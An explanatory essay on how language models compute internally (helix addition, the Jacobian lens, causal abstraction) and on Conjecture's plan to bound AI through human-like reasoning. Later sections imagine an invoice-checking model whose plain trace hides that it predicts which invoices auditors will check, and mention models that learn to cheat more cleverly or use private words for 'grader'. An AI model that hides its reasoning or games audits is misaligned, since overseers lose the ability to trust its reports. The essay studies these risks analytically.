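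A person could learn to add by Haiku's method, but they would need a more precise estimate than people usually make. Someone who rounds 36 to 40 and 59 to 60 gets 100, which is equally close to 95 and 105.

### Numbers on a dial

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reports a method that looks less familiar. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested three open models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1-8B, on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and the models got between 77% and 98% right.

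The researchers first looked at how GPT-J's internal activity changes from one number to the next. Part of it grows steadily with the number. Other parts repeat, most clearly every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, and they added a slower cycle of 100. The result is a kind of spiral, or helix, which describes each number $a$ by the value $a$ itself and by

$$\cos\frac{2\pi a}{T} \quad\text{and}\quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T} \quad\text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100.$$

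Each cosine and sine together give a position on a dial with $T$ marks. To add two numbers, the network can add their angles. On the dial with 10 marks, each mark is 36 degrees from the next, so 36 points to the 6, at 216 degrees, and 59 points to the 9, at 324 degrees. The angles add up to 540 degrees, or one and a half turns, which points to the 5. A network can get the same result by multiplying and subtracting, because

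$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y.$$

Here that gives (−0.81 × 0.81) − (−0.59 × −0.59), or about −1, which is the cosine of half a turn.

The large dial, with 100 marks, could give the whole answer, but its marks are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a little noise would turn 95 into 94 or 96. Combining a rough reading from the large dial with a precise one from the small dial would give 95 more reliably. This resembles Haiku's two paths, although the models are different.

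To check whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark used activation patching. For example, they could run the model on 12 + 59, replace its activity on the 12 with the activity that the helix formula predicts for 36, and see how much the score for 95 rises. Inserting the model's real activity for the replacement number raised the score by up to 8.34. The helix formula raised it by up to 7.21, and a polynomial with as many terms raised it by up to only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no meaningful effect.

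The researchers could not find the step that turns the helices for two numbers into the helix for their sum. They suspect that the models use the cosine formula above, but the evidence that the models represent numbers as helices is stronger than the evidence for how they combine those helices. The researchers also accept that the models may use this method alongside others.

People don't learn to add two-digit numbers with cosines, but they do something similar when they work out on a 12-hour clock that six hours after nine o'clock is three o'clock.

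### What happens inside a written step

If a model writes "6 + 9 = 15, carry 1" before it answers, and its answer depends on that line, it has used column addition in its written steps. This is true even if the network got the 15 from dial-like representations of numbers, just as a person can do column addition without their neurons carrying a 1. The carrying effect that Hu and Wang found in GPT-OSS-120B's traces is therefore compatible with a network that never carries within a forward pass.

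Haiku explained its sum after giving the answer, so the answer can't have depended on the explanation. This is good evidence against trusting a model's later account of how it reached an answer. It is weaker evidence against trusting reasoning traces, which come before the answer and which later passes take as input. But a trace can also mislead, because if a network already has 95 after one pass and writes out the column addition anyway, the text will look the same as if it had needed those steps.

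Mistakes might help tell these cases apart. Someone who forgets to carry gets 85, which is 10 too low. A bad estimate combined with the right last digit could give either 85 or 105. If a model's wrong answers are often 10 too high as well as 10 too low, it probably isn't doing column addition.

### How much fits into one forward pass

The more steps a network computes without writing them down, the less of its reasoning a reader can follow. Suppose a problem takes 12 steps. A model that does one step per line writes 12 lines, and a reader can follow all of them. A model that does three steps per line writes four lines, and the reader has to guess how it got from each line to the next. A model that can do all 12 steps at once may write only the answer.

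Haiku could already do two steps of reasoning in one pass. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it represented Texas internally before answering "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the answer became "Sacramento". They also found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas and worked alongside the two-step route.

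Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found a longer sequence in Claude Opus 4.5. The model correctly answered (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 = 49 without writing any working. Inside the network, 21 became the strongest candidate about 71% of the way through the layers. It was followed by 42 after roughly another 8% of the layers, and 49 reached the top only in the last layers. The model took the steps in the order a person would, so reasoning that a model doesn't write out can still be familiar.

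This is one short sum, but Opus 4.5's immediate answers in the filler-token test and GPT-6 Astra's nearly empty traces suggest that models can do much more without a trace. We can't tell from either finding how many steps fit into a pass. But they imply that a short, plain trace from a recent model may leave out most of the procedure, so we can't conclude from it that the whole procedure is human-like.

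### Words the model is ready to use

Gurnee and colleagues found Opus 4.5's intermediate numbers with a tool they call the Jacobian lens. It estimates which words the activity at a given layer tends to make the model produce, either immediately or later. For each layer $\ell$, they calculate

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the network's activity at layer $\ell$ on token $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is its final-layer activity on the same token or a later one. The fraction measures how much a small change in $h_{\ell,t}$ alters $h_{\text{final},t'}$, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over many tokens in 1,000 ordinary texts. Multiplying $h_{\ell,t}$ by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual output step gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens form a short list of words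 the model is ready to use, even if it never writes them.

In one test, the model completed a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared in the lens, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions like this, a swap put the expected new answer first in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. One possible reason for the failures is that the lens has patterns only for single tokens, and the model's own version of a concept may not match any of them closely.

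In another experiment, the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying an ordinary English sentence about an old painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". The model was following an instruction, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in normal use, but it does show that plain text can accompany unrelated reasoning.

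Evidence also suggests that written steps replace some of the computation the network would otherwise do internally. Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the ten strongest patterns that the lens found at each token, leaving out words the model was about to write. This harmed Sonnet 4.5's answers on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, much more when the model answered directly than when it wrote out its steps. The researchers think the network doesn't have to hold an intermediate result internally once the model has written it down. This supports treating the text of plain maths traces as part of how the model reaches its answers.

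The lens doesn't capture everything the network uses. In one test, the researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then changed its answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in the passage's language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The model evidently stores the language in more than one way, and writing Spanish doesn't depend on the version it uses to answer questions about the passage. A similar separation might explain how Haiku can add by one method and describe another.

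### What this suggests about mixed languages

Switching languages makes a trace look very different, but it may change little in the middle of the network. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, the model used largely the same features to find the answer each time. Other features determined the language of the answer.

The lens gave a similar result for Chinese. When asked for the opposite of 小 ("small"), the model answered 大 ("big"), and the lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" before the model answered. Swapping these for "long" and "longer" changed the Chinese answer to 长 ("long").

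These results support treating a Chinese word in an English trace as a change of notation. But they come from single-word answers, and the choice of language can matter on longer problems, as it did when researchers stopped QwQ from using English.

### Looking beneath odd text

Researchers could use the same tools to test odd traces from open models such as QwQ and DeepSeek V3.2. *J-Space*, an article on the Hugging Face website, applies the Jacobian lens to an open model, so the method isn't limited to Anthropic's systems.

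Suppose a model repeats a word 12 times while solving a maths problem. If the lens shows intermediate results during the repetitions, the network may be using the extra passes to calculate. Researchers could then swap one of those results for another number and see whether the answer changes. If it does, the network is using the repetitions to work out the answer, even though the repeated word means nothing. Researchers could also use the lens to check whether a model gives a word a private meaning. If "grader" appears in the lens whenever the model writes "watchers", that would be evidence that the model uses "watchers" to mean "grader".

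An empty result would be harder to interpret, because some computation doesn't show up in the lens. Gurnee and colleagues also sometimes get lists of words that they can't make sense of, even from ordinary text. Such a list could be noise, could reflect a concept that no single token names, or could reflect something real that people fail to recognise. The last would be a candidate xeno-representation, but the lens can't be used to distinguish it from the other two.

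Other methods translate a network's activity into whole sentences, which can show how "spider", "legs" and "eight" are related in a way that a list of those words can't. One approach is to insert the activity into a prompt and have the model describe it. Another is the natural language autoencoder, which Pierucci and colleagues describe as having two parts. The first turns the activity into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activity from that description alone. The closer the rebuilt activity is to the original, the more information the description has kept.

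Gurnee and colleagues warn that methods of this kind take more compute than the lens and are more likely to produce descriptions with no basis in the activity. Good reconstruction reduces that risk but doesn't guarantee normal English. The second part only needs to decode what the first part writes, so training could produce a private code between them, as happened when Facebook's negotiating bots drifted away from English. Unless training also keeps the descriptions in ordinary language, a fluent description might use words in private senses, a problem readers of o3's traces already have.

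### When any algorithm fits any network

All these experiments change something inside a network and check whether the output changes as expected. The formal version of this test is called causal abstraction. Researchers write an algorithm as a set of variables, each calculated from earlier ones. They then try to match each variable to a part of the network's activity. The network counts as implementing the algorithm if changing a variable and changing the matching activity have the same effect on the answer.

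Column addition, for example, has a variable for the carry, which is 1 for 36 + 59 and 0 for 11 + 12. Giving the first sum the carry from the second changes its answer from 95 to 85. Researchers can make the same change in the network by taking the activity that supposedly represents the carry in 11 + 12 and inserting it while the network works on 36 + 59. If the network does column addition, it should answer 85. If it works like Haiku, swapping the estimated size instead should give 25, which is close to 23 but still ends in 5. The score is the share of swaps that give the answer the algorithm predicts.

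*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that this test becomes trivial if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated. Under fairly weak conditions, every algorithm that solves a task then fits every network that solves it. The main condition is that different inputs produce different activity in every layer, so that no layer loses information about the input.

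This is roughly because the mapping can act as a codebook. If each of the 10,000 sums produces different activity, the mapping can identify the sum from the activity and label that activity "carry 1" or "carry 0", even if the network never uses a carry. When researchers change the label, the mapping can find and insert other activity that leads to the required answer. The column addition then happens in the mapping rather than in the network.

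Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. They used sentences such as one where Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm checks the order of the names and picks the right one. With a flexible mapping, it perfectly fitted language models with random weights, which had learned nothing and couldn't do the task. The fit was perfect even on examples kept out of the mapping's training. This goes beyond the proof, which guarantees only that a suitable mapping exists, not that anyone can find one that works on new examples.

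The usual remedy is to allow only linear mappings, which are roughly rotations of the network's activity. In the same experiment, linear mappings came close to a perfect score only when the model had finished training and could do the task. But a network may not store information in a linear form. The dials in GPT-J are an example, and Kantamneni and Tegmark present them as evidence against the strongest version of the linear assumption. Allowing only linear mappings could therefore miss a procedure that the network uses, while allowing more complicated ones could find a procedure that isn't there. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose how complicated the mapping should be.

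The results on addition and silent reasoning largely avoid this problem because their mappings are simple. The helix formula has nine terms and stops working when the numbers are shuffled, while a codebook would work in any order. Gurnee and colleagues calculate their lens once from ordinary text and do not refit it for each question. But these mappings identify only some of the quantities a network uses, not a complete algorithm.

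Decoding an odd trace raises the same difficulty, because a reader who can give any word any meaning, and change it from line to line, can read a dozen repetitions of "disclaim" as a valid proof. By contrast, six fixed definitions explain all of the private-word solution to the puzzle about five events. Someone who claims to have decoded a passage from o3 should write the glossary first and then test it on passages they haven't seen. If no short glossary works, the passage may be meaningless or alien, or nobody may have found the right glossary yet.

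## What this means for plans to limit AI to human-like reasoning

Some researchers hope to make AI safe by building only systems that reason as people do, because long experience has taught us what people can and can't do. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company, proposed such a plan in *Cognitive Emulation* in February 2023.

### From human-like steps to a bound

Conjecture aimed to build "predictably boundable systems", whose limits developers would know in advance. This is less ambitious than building an AI that people could safely leave alone to pursue humanity's interests. For example, Conjecture wanted a system that is "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". Anyone who knows how people play would then know roughly how far ahead the system could look and which traps it would miss.

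Under these plans, developers build a system from parts that each do a job the way a person would. If the system takes only human-like steps, its abilities should stay within the range familiar from experience with people, and its mistakes should look like human mistakes. Laws and workplace rules, which assume that everyone has human abilities, would then continue to work.

Conjecture also suggested a test for whether a system is human-like. Replacing a person with the system, in any arrangement that involves people, should not change the outcome much. Suppose a company requires two clerks to approve every payment. The rule works because one clerk usually can't talk the other into approving hundreds of false invoices. It should still work if a human-like system replaces one of the clerks. A system that can persuade almost anyone of almost anything would fail the test, because it could get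 the remaining clerk to approve the false invoices.

Leahy and Alfour used the word "Magic" for any computation that works for reasons nobody understands, which includes most of modern machine learning and a lot of human intuition. They accepted that a useful system would need some Magic, but they wanted developers to use as little as possible and keep track of where it was. They called any unmarked Magic a leak. They based this approach on the programming language Rust, which rules out certain memory errors unless a programmer marks a piece of code "unsafe".

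A commenter on Conjecture's post, an amateur chess player, questioned the chess example. The commenter looks only a few moves ahead and finds most good moves by an intuition that is impossible to explain. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, seemed to the commenter to play the same way, with an opaque network and some search. If AlphaZero counts as human-like, then being human-like doesn't limit a system to human ability, because AlphaZero plays better than any person. If it doesn't, someone has to specify the human reasons for a good move, and no grandmaster has managed to write them all down.

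### What Conjecture built

Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (July 2023) promised systems that would follow human reasoning processes and show their work in readable language. It claimed that large language models use logic "entirely different from how humans think", and gave GPT-4 as its example. GPT-4 wrote fluent English, so the claim didn't depend on odd language. Conjecture also ruled out autonomous agents and end-to-end training to produce a system's behaviour, so the plan excluded models trained by outcome-based reinforcement learning from the start, however they wrote.

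The next major account, *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024), proposed treating AI as software made of "cognitive programs", which are instructions that a manager could write on a sheet of paper and hand to an intern. Conjecture had released a platform called Tactics for running such programs and an early version of CTAC, a programming language for writing them. Cognitive emulation was the last of the roadmap's five phases, and the paper left the explanation of what human cognition is and how to achieve it "for another day".

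One inspiration was Voyager, in which GPT-4 plays the video game Minecraft by writing short programs. It saves programs, such as one for crafting a chest, so that later programs can reuse them. People can read each program before it runs, pause it while it runs, or study the record afterwards. But Leahy and Alfour pointed out that Voyager's library also filled up with badly designed entries such as "mineFiveCoalOresV2.js", so a library can be a mess even when people can read each program in it.

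Conjecture also wanted to control what the underlying model knows. An "empty language model" would first learn patterns of reasoning. Developers would then add facts one at a time and check how the model generalised from each. Conjecture couldn't afford to build one, so it worked on fine-tuning existing models instead.

Conjecture no longer seems to be pursuing the plan. According to the encyclopedia article *Connor Leahy*, Leahy announced in March 2026 that the Conjecture chapter was ending and that he was joining the nonprofit ControlAI as its US director. Conjecture doesn't appear to have published a system with a demonstrated bound on its abilities, or a method for calculating such a bound. Other developers could still take up the idea.

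### Which parts have to be human

The mechanism behind a reasoning step doesn't have to be human-like. Conjecture allowed either a neural network or ordinary code to carry out a step, as long as the result matched what human reasoning would produce and the step did nothing else. Claude 3.5 Haiku's method of adding, which combines a rough total with an exact last digit, would be acceptable for a part that only had to add. But the developer would need to know that the part did nothing else, which a reasoning trace can't establish.

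A plan to limit AI to human-like reasoning can allow non-human notation if the notation only renames things. For example, a system that solves puzzles by elimination can't solve any more of them in private words than in English. A notation that reorganises information is riskier, because it can make new steps possible. A commenter on Conjecture's post noted that people were bad at arithmetic until they had positional numerals, and concluded that nobody knows the upper limits of human ability. That uncertainty is a problem for the plan even without odd notation, because a system that reasons like a person could also invent better tools for thinking.

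Unfamiliar concepts are acceptable if people can learn them. If a step depends on a concept that nobody can learn, experience with people can't show what the step might lead to.

The procedure has to be human, because the bound is a claim about what people can achieve by certain steps. But a human procedure isn't enough to establish the bound if the system can learn. *Questions about Conjecure's CoEm proposal*, a list that three readers compiled in March 2023, compares this with understanding a two-year-old's brain perfectly, which would show what the child can do today but not what the same brain will be able to do at 30. A developer would therefore have to stop the system from learning or work out the bound again as it learned. Conjecture replied that it planned to answer the questions within a couple of weeks, but a commenter later asked whether it still intended to.

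### Four versions of an invoice checker

Suppose a company uses a reasoning model to check invoices. The company ordered 40 chairs, but the supplier delivered 38 and charged for 40. The model writes "Marinade 40, vantage 38, overboard" and rejects the invoice. If "marinade" means the quantity charged for, "vantage" means the quantity delivered and "overboard" means a mismatch, the model has checked the invoice the way a clerk would. In that case, the limit to human-like reasoning may well hold, and an auditor only needs to know what the three words mean.

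The translation has to be very reliable, though. If a trace contains 200 private words and the glossary translates each one correctly 99% of the time, the chance that the whole translation is correct is about 13%. Many of the errors won't matter, but the auditor can't tell in advance which ones will. The glossary also goes out of date whenever further training changes the meaning of a word. And an auditor may not think to look up a word like "watchers".

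Now suppose the model writes "Quantities match, supplier known, approve" but actually decides by predicting which invoices the auditors will open. It learned to do this from patterns across millions of records that no clerk could hold in mind. The company relies on spot checks because clerks can't predict which invoices the auditors will pick, but the model can. The limit to human-like reasoning has failed, and the trace doesn't show it. The auditor could test for this by editing the trace to show that only 10 chairs arrived. If the model still approves the invoice, comparing quantities wasn't the reason for its decision.

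If the same model wrote in gibberish, the bound would fail in the same way, but the company would have a reason to investigate. A non-human procedure that looks odd is safer than one that looks normal, as long as someone acts on the warning.

The last version writes plainly and takes only steps that a clerk might take, but much faster. A dishonest clerk could submit a false invoice, see whether it got through, and adjust the next one. At five attempts a day, the clerk would make about 1,250 in a working year, and a yearly audit would have a fair chance of catching the clerk before the losses grew. A system that made five attempts a second would make the same number in just over four minutes, so the audit would come far too late, even though each step is within human ability.

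Several readers raised this problem in 2023. One commenter on *Questions about Conjecure's CoEm proposal* asked whether a system that writes long texts in seconds, around the clock, is still within the human range. Under Conjecture's post, another reader pointed out that a company could hire someone instead of running one copy at human speed. A thousand copies at a thousand times human speed would be worth having, but they would do a million years of work every year, which the reader considered a completely different kind of system.

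Conjecture's ban on swarms of agents would help limit the number of copies. Human-like reasoning doesn't itself limit speed, so the developer would also have to set speed limits. A company could let the checker read and calculate quickly but submit only a few payments a day. This would protect the payment system but wouldn't stop the checker from planning at great length between payments.

### Whether to reject, translate or check

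One response to odd traces is to judge models trained by reinforcement learning unfit for use in a human-like system. This doesn't require proof that their procedures are non-human, because unexplained strangeness counts as a leak by Conjecture's standard. Nobody can explain what o3's repetitions of "disclaim" do, for example.

Writing style is a poor basis for choosing models. Suppose 50 of a developer's 1,000 candidate models use non-human procedures, and the developer rejects every model that writes oddly. If 60% of the non-human group and 50% of the human-like group write oddly, the developer rejects 505 models, only 30 of which use non-human procedures. The other 20 non-human models are among the 495 accepted, so the non-human share falls only from 5% to 4%. If only 3% of the human-like group wrote oddly, odd style would be much stronger evidence, and the developer would reject far fewer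 human-like models. The developer would still accept the same 20 non-human models, because they write plainly.

Rejecting all models trained this way, whatever their style, would avoid that problem but give up the most capable systems. A commenter on Conjecture's post argued that the plan resembled earlier AI methods that had worked far less well than deep learning. Leahy and Alfour conceded that their approach was slower and compared it with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue took a great deal of specialised human work and was far weaker than AlphaZero.

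Someone who thinks the oddness is only notation might keep these models and add a glossary or a rewording step. That would deal with the "marinade" version of the invoice checker, but not the version that predicts the auditors' choices, because that trace is already in plain English. Readers may also fail to understand the reasoning even after it is translated. Another commenter on Conjecture's post remarked that anyone who looked into Einstein's mind without knowing classical mechanics would understand nothing. Einstein's reasoning was human, but a dictionary of his words wouldn't help such a person much. They might need to study physics for years first, and an auditor with a thousand traces to read each day doesn't have time for that.

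It may therefore be better to ask whether people can check each step instead of whether it resembles human reasoning. A computer can verify every line of a formal proof without any information about how someone found it. A commenter on Conjecture's post also thought that developers should aim for something better than a human design from the beginning, because people are hard to interpret, hard to persuade and often unethical.

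A series of correct steps can still lead somewhere dangerous. A chemist can check that each reaction in a sequence works and end up with a nerve agent. Checking steps also requires a standard of correctness, which exists for proofs but not for judgments like "this supplier seems trustworthy". Conjecture wanted to copy people because it expected experience to show what the whole system could do, even where nobody could write down a rule for each step.

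That experience is less useful when a system runs at a thousand times human speed. Checkable steps and explicit limits on speed, number of copies and access to the outside world would provide most of the protection that Conjecture wanted. They would also work for methods that people could follow but wouldn't choose, such as listing 120 orders. Human-like reasoning would still be useful for judgements that nobody can check line by line.

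### Why readable wording may not restore the bound

A developer might try to fix odd traces by rewarding readable ones. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and gets the right answer every time. Four use a familiar method and four use an unfamiliar one. In each group, two traces are readable and two are odd. A right answer earns 1 point and a readable trace earns another 0.2, so attempts with readable traces score 1.2, those with odd traces score 1, and the average is 1.1.

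Each plain attempt therefore gets +0.1 and each odd one −0.1. The plain attempts total +0.4 and the odd ones −0.4, so training makes the wording plainer. Each method has two plain attempts and two odd ones, so its total is zero and training favors neither method. After enough training, all the traces might read well while the model still used the unfamiliar method half the time. If that method also gave more right answers, training would make both the method and the plain wording more common.

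The reward could change the procedure if the unfamiliar method worked only in an odd notation. All four attempts that used it would score 1, and training would discourage the method along with the wording. The model could also learn to keep using the method while writing a plain account of something else. This is easier when the method takes only a few forward passes than when the model must store intermediate results in the text.

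Training against cheating has had a similar result. Christiano (2026) argues in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. He is describing what models do rather than how they write, but in both cases the training acts only on what the grader can detect.

The short or nearly empty traces that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 are a different problem, because a glossary can't translate a step that isn't in the text. Rewarding readable wording wouldn't reliably restore the missing step either, since a short, fluent trace would earn the reward without it.

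A developer who wanted to use such a model as a human-like part could first test how much it can do without writing, by giving it problems of increasing length and making it answer immediately. If it handled three dependent steps but failed at six, it would probably need to use the text several times during a 30-step job, so an auditor would have something to test. If it could do all 30 steps without writing, even a perfectly readable trace might leave out the whole procedure. The developer would then have to divide the job among smaller models that could do less without writing, and would probably lose some of the ability that made Astra attractive.
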